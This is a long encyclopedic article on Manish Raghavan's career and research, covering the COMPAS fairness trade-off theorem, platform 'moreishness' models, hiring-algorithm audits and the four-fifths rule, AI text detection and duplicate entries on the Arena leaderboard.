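# Manish Raghavan: career and research on algorithmic decision-making

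## Career: Berkeley, Cornell, Harvard and MIT

Manish Raghavan is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He studies how people are affected when algorithms help decide whom an employer hires, whom a court detains, how a hospital treats a patient and what a website shows next. His best-known papers are about conflicts between definitions of fairness, the limits of statistical tests for discrimination in hiring, and the drawbacks of many firms relying on one algorithm. He holds a joint post in MIT's business school and its computer science department, and much of his work draws on economics and law.

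Most of the algorithms Raghavan studies are predictive. A predictive algorithm uses recorded facts about a person or a case, such as age, past arrests or a test result, to predict something that nobody has observed yet. Its developers usually fit a rule that would have predicted the known outcomes of past cases well. The prediction is often a risk score, a number that estimates the probability that something is true of a person, such as that the police will arrest them again. If the score is a good one, it will turn out to be true of about three in ten of the people who get a 0.3. A judge, a doctor or a recruiter still has to decide what to do with the score, and much of Raghavan's research is about that step.

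### Berkeley and Cornell, 2012–2021

Raghavan wanted to be a doctor until just before college, according to MIT EECS's *Algorithms and AI for a better world*. He studied at the University of California, Berkeley, from 2012 to 2016, where he earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer science and was a teaching assistant for four semesters. In an interview with Kral (2019) for Cornell's Graduate School, he said Berkeley's emphasis on social justice moved him beyond the purely technical side of algorithm design.

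Raghavan first worked at Cornell in a summer job from May to August 2015. He and Jon Kleinberg, a professor of computer science and information science, worked on a mathematical model of people with present bias, the habit of giving too much weight to immediate costs and rewards. The people in the model are "sophisticated", meaning they know about their bias and plan around it. The work became a conference paper in 2016, and that year Raghavan returned to Cornell for a PhD. He told Kral that Kleinberg was "the biggest reason" for the choice. Behavioral economics has remained part of his research.

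Two fellowships paid for much of the doctorate. The National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship, a federal award for graduate students in the sciences, ran from 2017 to 2021, and a Microsoft Research PhD Fellowship from 2018 to 2020. The second grew out of an internship. Raghavan's 2022 CV gives the sequence of his industry jobs:

- Microsoft Research, New York, summer 2017: fairness in systems that learn by trial and error which option to show each user.
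- Google, Mountain View, summer 2018: user behavior on social media, and the problem of choosing whom to interview or test when each check costs something.
- Facebook, New York, from May 2019: first as a research intern, then from September 2019 to August 2021 as a visiting researcher.

Raghavan worked at Facebook during the last two years of his PhD. He evaluated the social impacts of the company's products and wrote teaching material on algorithmic fairness. He and 15 others also wrote *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a technical report on applying fairness methods to systems already in use. He lists the report among his publications, under *Other Writing*. He had therefore worked at one of the companies concerned before he wrote about how social media platforms misread their users.

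### The dissertation

Raghavan finished the PhD in 2021 with a dissertation titled *The Societal Impacts of Algorithmic Decision-Making*. He told the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2022) that he wanted to "rigorously work through the consequences of deploying algorithms", especially predictive ones. His starting point was that many algorithms in common use are decades old, and that their designers did not necessarily have consequential decisions about people in mind. Such an algorithm optimizes for one objective and ignores everything else. He gave Kral the example of a program built to make advertising efficient, which may end up not showing certain job advertisements to women. This can happen without anyone asking for it if nobody has ruled it out, and he concluded that legal and moral constraints will generally fail unless someone writes them in explicitly.

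The chapters of *The Societal Impacts of Algorithmic Decision-Making* fall into three parts, which correspond loosely to computer science, economics and law. The computer science part opens with the fairness theorem that Raghavan proved with Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, continues with a follow-up on calibration, and then covers the Microsoft work. The Microsoft chapter is about a side effect of learning by trial and error. A system has to experiment on some users, and the presence of one group can leave another worse off.

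This part draws on the idea from economics that people have biases and incentives, and that an algorithm's effects depend on both. One chapter models hiring committees with implicit bias, meaning that they unknowingly undervalue candidates from one group. Kleinberg and Raghavan used the model to study the Rooney Rule, which requires an employer to shortlist at least one candidate from the affected group. They derived conditions under which the rule raises the quality of the people selected, so that the employer gains as well as the candidates. Another chapter deals with people who know how an evaluator will score them. For example, a student may be able to raise a test mark by studying or by cheating, and the problem is to find a scoring rule that gives the student more reason to study. The remaining chapter covers algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

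The legal material is closest to practice and includes an audit of companies that sell hiring algorithms and a chapter on the explanations that lenders give to people they turn down. US law requires lenders to state their principal reasons for a refusal. Computer scientists have proposed a second kind of explanation, the counterfactual, which might tell an applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Raghavan pointed out that such advice depends on the assumptions that the applicant can act on it, that doing so changes nothing else important in the applicant's life, and that the lender will still be using the same model when the applicant comes back.

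The three parts are only loosely connected as an argument, as Raghavan acknowledged when he told ACM that interdisciplinary work does not divide cleanly. The chapters began as separate papers with different co-authors, but they share a method. In each, Raghavan and his co-authors write down a precise model of a decision, work out its consequences, and check them against what the law or common sense was meant to protect. According to the publisher's summary, the book offers no easy solutions.

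Raghavan's thesis won the 2021 Doctoral Dissertation Award from the ACM, the main international society for computing, as Harvard CRCS reported on June 2, 2022, in *CRCS Postdoc Manish Raghavan awarded 2021 ACM Doctoral Dissertation Award*. Cornell's computer science department gave the thesis a prize in 2022, and SIGecom, the ACM's group for economics and computation, gave it an honorable mention. ACM Books published the thesis in September 2023.

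### Harvard and MIT, 2021 to the present

Raghavan was a postdoctoral fellow from August 2021 to August 2022 at Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society, which focused on computing in the public interest and closed in 2025. There he worked with Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist known for her work on the mathematics of privacy.

Raghavan joined the MIT faculty in August 2022 with a joint appointment in the Sloan School of Management and the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (EECS). The appointment runs through the Schwarzman College of Computing, which MIT set up to connect computing with its other fields and which created several such joint positions. When ACM asked why a computer scientist would go to a business school, Raghavan said that he wanted to broaden the scope of his work and make it more appealing to business audiences. He and Mullainathan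 are both principal investigators at MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems. Raghavan holds the Drew Houston (2005) Career Development chair and was still an assistant professor in December 2026, according to MIT Sloan's *Manish Raghavan*.

Raghavan's 2026 CV lists an EECS course on artificial intelligence, decision-making and society, which he taught with Ashia Wilson and, in its first year, Aleksander Mądry. It also lists a course on the ethics of computing, which he taught with the philosopher Brad Skow in fall 2025. For business students, he teaches Artificial Intelligence for Business, which requires no programming. According to Husband's *Making Good Business Decisions About AI*, Raghavan told an alumni audience that most machine learning classes teach students to solve a particular problem, while his own course is about what one would do with the solution.

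People often "mistake predictive problems for causal problems", Raghavan said in that talk, and the two call for quite different methods. A drug company that only observed the patients who took its drug could learn to predict who recovers, but it would not learn whether the drug made them recover. To find that out, it would need a trial that randomly assigns some patients a placebo. A firm that buys a prediction tool to decide whom to treat, promote or call back may also need a causal answer, which the tool cannot give. He also said the audience would be surprised at how many people buy machine learning products off the shelf and then have no real feedback mechanism for improving them.

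### Collaborators

Raghavan rarely publishes alone. Kleinberg, who works on algorithms and networks, co-authored 17 of the 38 conference and journal papers in Raghavan's 2026 CV. Their joint papers tend to derive a surprising result from a simple mathematical model. The latest dates from July 2024, and Raghavan has since published mostly with students and with colleagues at MIT and elsewhere.

Mullainathan contributed expertise in economics and behavioral science. He won a MacArthur fellowship and co-founded MIT's Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab, which promotes randomized trials in development policy. He is now a professor at MIT in both economics and EECS. He worked with Raghavan on the fairness theorem and, years later, on a model of platform users whose immediate wants conflict with their longer-term ones. The paper on that model won the Exemplary Applied Modeling Track Paper Award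 at the 2022 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation.

Barocas works on the ethics and policy of machine learning, and wrote a standard textbook, *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), with the computer scientists Hardt and Narayanan. He and Karen Levy, who studies the social and legal side of technology, were at Cornell during Raghavan's doctorate. Raghavan's work on hiring law began with them. Barocas is the source of Raghavan's attention to what vendors, employers and courts actually do, which a theorem about scores leaves out.

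Raghavan's work with Dwork covers privacy and networks. They have studied how people find jobs through their contacts and how moderation rules shape online communities. They have also worked on the US census, including the effects of "swapping", which means exchanging some households' records between places so that nobody can identify an individual in the published tables.

Rohan Alur, a younger co-author who joined the work as a doctoral student at MIT, has studied with Raghavan and the MIT professor Devavrat Shah when human experts can improve an algorithm's predictions. One of their cases is the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a checklist that hospitals use to sort patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Raghavan told MIT EECS that the score does about as well as doctors on average, but that there may be small groups of patients for whom it is wrong and the doctors are likely to be right. The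 researchers aim to identify those patients in advance.

Raghavan, first author Chris Hays and three colleagues won the best paper award at the 2023 Web Conference for a study of software that detects automated accounts, or bots, on Twitter. Researchers had reported very high accuracy for such tools. The team found that very simple rules did nearly as well on most of the standard test datasets, and that tools trained on some datasets did poorly on others. The high scores came largely from how people had collected and labeled the data, and were weak evidence that the tools could detect bots in practice.

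Raghavan's most recent honor is the AI2050 Early Career Fellowship, dated October 14, 2026. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, runs AI2050 to support work on hard problems in making artificial intelligence beneficial. The early career fellowship funds three-year projects by researchers who do not yet have tenure. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, counts 28 fellows in the 2026 cohort. Six are senior fellows, including Mullainathan, as Moore and Halpern (2026) report in *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows*.

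### Two papers on generative AI

Until recently, Raghavan wrote mainly about algorithms that score or rank people. Several of his 2026 papers deal with generative AI, but they address much the same questions.

One of these papers extends the problem of the Twitter bots to AI-written text. A teacher or editor who suspects that a language model wrote something can run it through a detector, which is itself a model trained on examples of human and machine writing to tell them apart. After that training, new language models appear, people's writing habits change, and some users disguise machine text so that it reads as human. Researchers use the term distribution shift for the resulting mismatch between the text being checked and the text used to train the detector.

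Kevin Ren and Nikhil Garg of Cornell Tech, with Raghavan, applied a method called test-time adaptation, in which a detector keeps adjusting its internal settings after release as new texts come in. It does not need to be retrained from scratch, and nobody has to label the new texts as human or machine. *Helping AI text detectors keep up with changing conditions* (Zewe, 2026) reports that in the experiments a commercial detector caught only about 27% of the disguised AI text, while the adaptive method reached 93% accuracy. The two figures are not quite comparable, because accuracy normally also counts human text correctly left alone. A student facing an accusation would also need to know the share of honest writers whom the detector flags. Raghavan has been cautious about the longer run, saying in remarks quoted by MIT Sloan that it "isn't entirely clear if this will be a solvable problem".

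The other paper concerns public rankings in which AI companies compete. On Arena (formerly LMArena and Chatbot Arena), users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if a company enters the same model more than once.

They started from the Bradley–Terry model, the statistical model Arena uses. It gives each AI model a hidden quality R, and the first of two models wins a vote with probability exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)), so equal qualities give even odds. Arena estimates the qualities that best fit the votes and ranks the models by them. The order of the leading models is uncertain because they are close in quality and votes are limited. When the paper appeared, the top model beat the 20th in only 58% of their contests,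 and a typical pair had been compared tens to hundreds of times. Over 100 votes, chance alone moves an observed win rate by about five percentage points in either direction.

A duplicate therefore gives the company a second chance at a high ranking, because each copy draws its own votes and the company can advertise whichever one lands higher. The duplicate is also a new competitor, which shifts every model's estimated quality up or down. Hays and colleagues proved that this shift is small, and that duplicates help the company when a model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first in a category the company cares about. An earlier experiment by other researchers had shown the effect of chance on the live site, where one of several identical copies finished several places above another.

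Their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each company to rank its own entries. Wherever the votes contradict the company's order, the site gives the models involved the lowest of their estimated scores. Suppose a company enters a model and its duplicate, and ranks the original first. If the original scores 1.0 and the duplicate scores 1.2 by luck, both receive 1.0. If the duplicate scores 0.8, the original keeps its 1.0. Either way, the company's best score is the one the original earned. Only the small competitor effect remains, which limits the gain from any manipulation to the order of 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair. Four times as many votes would halve that limit.

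Under the scheme, companies must know which of their own models is better and report it truthfully. To the extent that they can, the overall ranking also becomes more accurate, and in the simulations it improved even when companies got some of the order wrong. The proofs assume that all voters share one underlying standard of quality, though real users surely differ. Hays and colleagues chose that assumption because it favors Arena's existing method, and even under it, duplicates gave companies an advantage.

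## Fair risk scores and what users want: work with Kleinberg and Mullainathan

### The dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of rearrest. Courts in many parts of the United States used it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 based on a questionnaire that covers topics such as prior arrests, employment and housing, but not race.

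ProPublica's reporters obtained records from Broward County, Florida, and compared defendants' risk scores with whether they were later rearrested. Black defendants had received higher scores than white defendants, both among those who were rearrested and among those who were not. False alarms were therefore more common among Black defendants, while low scores for people who were later rearrested were more common among white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. Defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate whatever their race, so a judge had no reason to read a 7 differently for a Black defendant. The two sides hardly disagreed about the data, as Raghavan (2024) recalls in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, but they disagreed about how to measure racial bias.

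While the argument was going on, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, put both positions into one mathematical framework. Call the people who have the predicted property positives (here, those who will be rearrested) and everyone else negatives. The share of positives in a group is its base rate. The score is a probability between 0 and 1, and there are three conditions it might meet:

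- Calibration within groups: among the people in each group who get a score of v, a fraction v are positives.
- Balance for the positive class: positives get the same average score in every group.
- Balance for the negative class: negatives get the same average score in every group.

Northpointe defended its risk scores as calibrated, while ProPublica objected that they were unbalanced. Calibration and balance are both reasonable requirements. If a score of 0.3 meant a 35% risk in one group and a 25% risk in another, a judge would have an incentive to take race into account. If balance for the negative class fails, harmless people in one group get higher risk scores on average than harmless people in the other.

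### Why the conditions conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that scores can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. With perfect prediction, every positive gets a 1 and every negative a 0. With equal base rates, giving everyone the base rate as a score meets all three conditions but is useless to a judge. More informative scores may exist, but they aren't guaranteed to.

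Requiring the conditions to hold only approximately does not help much. The smaller the violations allowed, the closer the data must be to perfect prediction or equal base rates. The Broward County data are close to neither. Black and white defendants had different rates of recorded rearrest, and Northpointe's own analysis found that the tool had an AUC of about 0.7. This means that a randomly chosen defendant who was rearrested would have a higher score than a randomly chosen one who was not about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

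In a small example of the conflict, two groups have 100 people each, everyone gets a risk score of either 0.8 or 0.2, and the scores are calibrated in both groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 0.8 | 50, of whom 40 are positives | 20, of whom 16 are positives |
| People with a score of 0.2 | 50, of whom 10 are positives | 80, of whom 16 are positives |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
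| Average score of positives | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Average score of negatives | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Nobody has tampered with these scores, and a score of 0.8 is equally reliable in both groups. But negatives in Group 1 still get higher scores on average than negatives in Group 2, because more of them share a score with many positives.

The proof is short. Take a group of N people, of whom k are positives. If the scores are calibrated, ten people with a score of 0.8 include eight positives, and their scores also add up to eight. The same goes for every other score, so the scores of the whole group add up to k. Now let x be the average score of the negatives and y the average score of the positives. There are N − k negatives and k positives, so

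(N − k)x + ky = k.

Unless y is 1, this can be rearranged as x / (1 − y) = k / (N − k). The right-hand side is the number of positives for each negative, which depends only on the base rate. It is 50/50 = 1 in Group 1 and 32/68, or about 0.47, in Group 2. The balance conditions require both groups to have the same x and y, so x / (1 − y) would have to equal both 1 and 0.47. This is impossible, so the conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect, with y = 1 and therefore x = 0.

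The argument applies to a judge who estimates risk from experience as well as to a computer, so replacing COMPAS with human judgment would not remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend one definition of fairness over another. The theorem also does not establish whether the base rates are accurate. COMPAS predicts arrests, which record only what the police did. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the recorded base rates will differ even where behavior does not, and a perfectly calibrated score will reproduce the difference.

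### Can one settle for less?

An obvious compromise is to keep calibration and equalize only one kind of error. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues studied this option in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017). If developers have already made the scores as accurate as they can for both groups, they can equalize the error rates only by raising the rate in the group where it is lower. The best way to do this while keeping calibration is to pick some members of that group at random and replace their individual scores with the group's base rate.

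In the example above, raising the average score of Group 2's negatives to Group 1's 0.32 requires giving all 100 members of Group 2 a score of 0.32. The scores then no longer distinguish between members of the group. Group 2's positives also average 0.32, against 0.68 in Group 1, so the gap between the positives doubles from 0.18 to 0.36.

Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three real datasets. On income data, they could equalize one type of error between women and men, but the gap in the other type grew. On heart disease data, the compromise did little harm, mainly because the two age groups were already nearly equal on the chosen measure. On the COMPAS data, the compromise was impossible because one group's scores would have had to be worse than giving everyone in it the base rate. They concluded that it may be wiser to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to seek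 a weakened version of both. Better data on the group with more errors would help more than any adjustment, since it would reduce the errors themselves.

### Are all three conditions really about fairness?

Philosophers have questioned whether there is a dilemma here. Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that of the statistical conditions in the literature, only calibration could be a requirement of fairness. In his main example, people hold coins of known bias, and an algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. Suppose that in one room half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half 10%, and in another room the figures are 60% and 40%. The base rate is 50% in both rooms, and no algorithm can do better than to use each coin's bias as its owner's score. But the average score of people whose coins land heads is 0.82 in the first room and only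 0.52 in the second. The scores are far from satisfying balance, yet it is hard to see who has been wronged.

I think the example succeeds against the claim that balance is always necessary.

 

Hedden allows that a failure of balance can be evidence of unfairness, and he distinguishes the fairness of a prediction from the fairness of what people do with it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a reply that mainly argues that his reasoning does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today. The coin case relies on a score that equals the true chance, but nobody knows a defendant's true chance of rearrest, and a questionnaire may capture it better for one group than for another. Unequal averages are therefore a reason to look for a fault, though they do not prove one.

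Raghavan gave his own answer in the 2024 essay, which surveys the debate and finds no consensus. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, for instance, argues that calibration is about what to believe, whereas fairness is about how to act. Alexandra Chouldechova, who proved a similar impossibility result at about the same time, showed that if a high-risk label harms the person who gets it, unequal error rates put more of that harm on one group. Raghavan does not take a side. He concludes that no standard set of tests can certify an algorithm as fair in every setting, because any algorithm will fail some of them, so whoever makes the decision has to take a position on what fairness requires in their setting and defend it.

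He also asks why a decision should depend on a prediction at all. A court could respond to a high score by offering support instead of detention. The theorem would still apply, but Raghavan suggests that unequal errors may trouble us less when the purpose is to help. That seems right if there is enough help for everyone, but if places are scarce, a person in need who gets too low a score goes without, so balance matters again. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan 2025) goes further and argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely related to what happens to people, so one has to study the organization that uses it.

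### A user with two minds

Clicks are an imperfect record of what people like, just as rearrest is an imperfect record of crime. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host, wanting to please, refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping that the host would take it away. Online platforms can make the same mistake when they treat time spent as a sign of satisfaction.

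Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. If the item on the screen appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. If it does not, the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self knows this and stays away from the platform if it expects a visit to do more harm than good. The model counts only the reflective self's benefit as the user's benefit.

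Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. The paper calls this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which wastes time worth W. Hence

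expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Take v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, and let the platform make its content more and more moreish:

| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

Visits get longer and benefit the user less until the user suddenly quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". When moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the setting that maximizes time spent leaves the user with exactly zero benefit.

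The platform cannot see the last column. Suppose it observes visits of five items. These could come from p = 0.75, as in the table, with a benefit of 1. They could also come from content that never hooks anyone but holds the reflective self's interest for longer, with p = 0, q = 0.8 and a benefit of 10. The platform could not distinguish these cases from more data on visit length alone.

In the paper's model, content that appeals to the impulsive self may also be more enjoyable on reflection, in which case some moreishness is good for the user. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximizing time spent comes close to maximizing benefit. But time spent can be a poor measure of benefit even without impulsiveness, as when a platform offers a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done.

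### Which design changes help

The clearest case is a suggested break, which gives the reflective self another chance to leave. A break may prompt users who are merely hooked to leave without driving away those who still want to read, so it helps most where content is most moreish. If many people leave right after a break, that is a sign of moreish content. Turning off autoplay should help for the same reason, since it makes users choose the next video.

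A longer list of recommendations gives the reflective self better options, but each thumbnail is another chance to tempt the impulsive self. If each thumbnail does so 10% of the time, at least one in a list of ten will do so about 65% of the time. A platform that tests lists of different lengths and keeps the one with the longest visits will therefore often show too many recommendations, though Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan found exceptions.

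A platform can use surveys to learn what kind of content it has. Surveys produce far too few answers to replace click data, but the platform can use them to check whether people are happier after longer visits. If satisfaction rises with visit length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also moreish. A platform should not simply minimize the time that people regret, because that time is also zero for people who never visit.

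These results come from a theoretical model, which assumes that users correctly foresee what a visit will be like and leaves out habits that build up over months. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy, and some were happier. Those findings fit the model but would also fit other explanations.

### Predicting behavior and inferring what is behind it

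*The Inversion Problem* (2023), which Raghavan wrote with Kleinberg, Mullainathan and the economist Jens Ludwig, extends the argument to any algorithm that learns from human behavior. A submarine's sonar records how long sound takes to return, and turning those times into distances requires physics. Raghavan and his coauthors argue that inferring what people want or know from what they do similarly requires psychology. They call this an inversion problem because it involves working backwards from behavior to the mental state that produced it.

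Their best evidence comes from an audit of Facebook by Ludwig, Mullainathan and two colleagues. Facebook's Feed, which ranks friends' posts, placed posts by friends of another race lower, even after the researchers accounted for the user's interest in the content. When asked directly, users said they valued posts by friends of their own race and of other races about equally. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, which people use more deliberately, showed no such pattern. This suggests that Feed had learned a bias from users' quick, automatic clicks, one that users would not endorse on reflection.

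Algorithms that imitate experts have the same problem. A program trained on radiologists' diagnoses learns from all of them, including those made when the radiologists were tired. Some studies suggest that radiologists' errors are as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift, yet the authors knew of no medical algorithm that corrected for fatigue. They had no direct evidence of how much harm this does in practice.

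Their proposed remedies are partial. A platform could compare quick behavior, such as clicking, with slower behavior, such as reading to the end or commenting. It could also survey a small sample of users and apply what it learns to similar people. Search engines already make a similar correction, allowing for the fact that people click on the top result partly because it is at the top. But no general method exists yet, and psychology mostly predicts the direction of a bias, whereas an algorithm would need its size. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023), a comment that Raghavan co-wrote, makes a similar case for bringing psychology into design.

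Who decides what a user really wants is a harder question. *The Inversion Problem* defines preferences as what people would choose if they deliberated more, and acknowledges that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. Some people who spend an evening on celebrity gossip are doing exactly what they want. A platform that overrides their clicks is also guessing at their preferences, although a survey at least gives them a say.

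### Would companies want to do this?

In the model, a platform tries to make its users happy but fails because it misreads them. Raghavan thinks real companies have some reason to try. He told MIT EECS that users' long-term satisfaction matters even for purely commercial reasons, and that enough people at these companies want to make everyone happier but lack the tools. He called this hope "idealistic".

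A company that earns money from every advertisement it shows may understand its users well and still prefer longer visits. In the table above, such a company would choose a moreishness of 0.8 on purpose, and a better model of its users would help it find that point. The risk of losing users pushes the other way, because in the model those with better uses for their time leave first as content gets more moreish. A company that tracks how many people come back, as well as how long they stay, would notice the loss. Whether it would lose enough money to change course depends on how readily people leave, which cannot be determined from the model.

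## Hiring algorithms and discrimination law: work with Barocas

An employer that screens applicants badly may have to defend itself in court. In his work with Barocas, Raghavan examines what US discrimination law requires of hiring algorithms and whether vendors' tests of them would detect discrimination.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

US law recognizes two kinds of employment discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact means using a selection practice that disadvantages a protected group without a sufficient job-related reason, whatever the employer intended. Hiring algorithms mostly raise concerns about disparate impact, since a model that isn't given applicants' sex can still pass fewer women.

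A disparate-impact case has up to three steps:

1. The applicants who sue show, usually with statistics, that a practice screens out a protected group disproportionately.
2. The employer can reply that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. For a test, this usually means validating it, which is to show that the scores say something about performance at work.
3. The applicants can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer as well with less disparity.

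The four-fifths rule is part of the first step. Four federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in their guidelines on employee selection. The agencies compare each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate, and generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). If 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women pass a test, the ratio is 0.42/0.60 = 0.70, which is below the threshold. If 48 women passed, the ratio would be 0.80, which meets it.

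The agencies meant the rule to guide where they looked. Courts have generally declined to treat it as the legal test, as Raghavan and the law professor Kim explain in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (2024). An employer can lose with a ratio above 0.80 and win with one below it. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2024), Watkins and Chen likewise criticize computer scientists for mistaking one part of the doctrine for the whole. But the 1978 guidelines excuse an employer from validating a test that has no adverse impact. Validation is technical and expensive, so employers have a strong reason to keep the ratio above 0.80.

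### What vendors disclosed in 2019

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examined companies that sell hiring algorithms, at a time when outsiders knew little about how these algorithms worked. The researchers started with 322 companies, mostly from a list of the best-funded recruiting start-ups, and narrowed them to 18. They dropped companies that had no English-language website, did not assess applicants at the screening stage, or used no predictive technology or published too little to tell. In April 2019 they searched each remaining vendor's whole website, including reports and webinars. They did not request product demonstrations because they wanted to know what the public could find out.

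Eleven vendors used questionnaires, six analyzed video interviews and six used games, with some overlap. Eight built models from data on the client's past and current employees, and the client chose what to predict, such as sales, performance reviews or how long people stayed. Such a model favors applicants who resemble the people the client has already hired. If managers underrate some of those people in their reviews, the model learns to underrate similar applicants.

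Fifteen of the 18 vendors mentioned bias, but 13 published nothing about validation. Only Good&Co offered several validation studies, and these covered its personality tests, not the algorithm that recommended people for "culture fit". Seven vendors made claims about legal compliance or adverse impact, and three of them named the four-fifths rule. Every concrete claim about fairness concerned equal selection rates.

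HireVue and pymetrics gave the fullest account of how they removed bias. They built a model and compared its pass rates across groups. If the gap was too large, they removed or downweighted the inputs most closely correlated with race or sex, then tested again. Both reported little loss of accuracy.

An older method would lose less information. The US Employment Service used to report scores on its General Aptitude Test Battery as percentiles within each ethnic group. An employer who took the top tenth of every group selected from each at the same rate and still got its best scorers. Congress banned the practice in 1991. The vendors therefore used race and sex only while building a model, never as inputs to the finished model.

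The study established that the vendors who made specific promises were all aiming at the same statistical target. Websites cannot show whether a particular model discriminates or works at all, and some vendors may have done more than they published. Vendors' practices may also have changed since 2019.

### Building a model to pass the test

The four-fifths rule was a first check on decisions that employers had already made. A vendor can instead keep adjusting a model during development until it satisfies the rule. The employer who buys the model then has no adverse impact to explain and, under the guidelines, no duty to validate it by showing that it picks good employees. Applicants may never get past the first step of a lawsuit.

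A model that scores people at random also passes the test, so passing doesn't show that a tool identifies good candidates. It also doesn't show that the tool works equally well for everyone. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, 20 in each group would do the job well, and the tool passes 20 from each. The ratio of the two pass rates is 1.0. But if 16 of those who pass from Group A are good candidates and only 8 from Group B are, the tool has turned away 4 good candidates in Group A and 12 in Group B. Psychologists call this differential validity, and it can arise when developers have less data on one group. A tool may also be right about most people in both groups but wrong about someone with an unusual career, a problem that Sarah Cen and Raghavan address in *The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2023).

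The four-fifths rule is also a crude measure. A firm that hires three of ten men and two of ten women fails with a ratio of 0.67, but hiring one more woman and one fewer man would make it fail in the other direction. A process that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails, while one that hires 90% and 73% passes. Statistical significance tests account for small numbers, but with enough data they flag trivial gaps. Many tools also produce a score rather than a yes or no. A vendor can pick a cutoff that both groups pass at equal rates while the ranking above it still favors one group, which matters if the recruiter calls candidates in order.

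Raghavan and Kim add that whether a model passes depends on the applicants it is tested on. A model that passes in New York may fail in Atlanta, and a vendor could improve its result by adding well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to the test data. A regulator could not easily prevent this by keeping one official dataset, because different tools need different kinds of data, such as videos or questionnaires.

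Raghavan and Kim would keep the comparison of selection rates because it does not depend on records of who performed well, so biased performance reviews cannot distort it. They would add three measurements before release: how well the tool predicts overall, how well it predicts for each group, and whether the same score means the same thing in each group (the calibration condition from the COMPAS dispute). Developers can measure these in advance because they have outcomes for past employees. Once the tool is in use, nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Raghavan and Kim also oppose giving legal immunity to firms that pass an audit, since this would reward firms for choosing data that makes their tools look good.

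Vendors answer much of this criticism by arguing, with good reason, that human recruiters are worse. Decades of field experiments have found that employers discriminate against women and ethnic minorities, including one in which Mullainathan and the economist Marianne Bertrand sent out résumés under white- and Black-sounding names. Testers can also rerun an algorithm on the same thousand applications with one detail changed, which they can't do with a recruiter. The vendor PredictiveHire claimed that "AI bias is testable, hence fixable." Raghavan accepts the first half of that claim, and his proposals for audits depend on it. But a test protects applicants only if somebody runs the right one and outsiders can check the result, and in 2019 most vendors disclosed very little that would let them do so.

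### Many equally accurate models

In the third step of a disparate-impact case, an applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that serves the employer equally well. This step used to matter little. Few applicants won this way, and finding such an alternative was slow and expensive until machine learning made it cheap.

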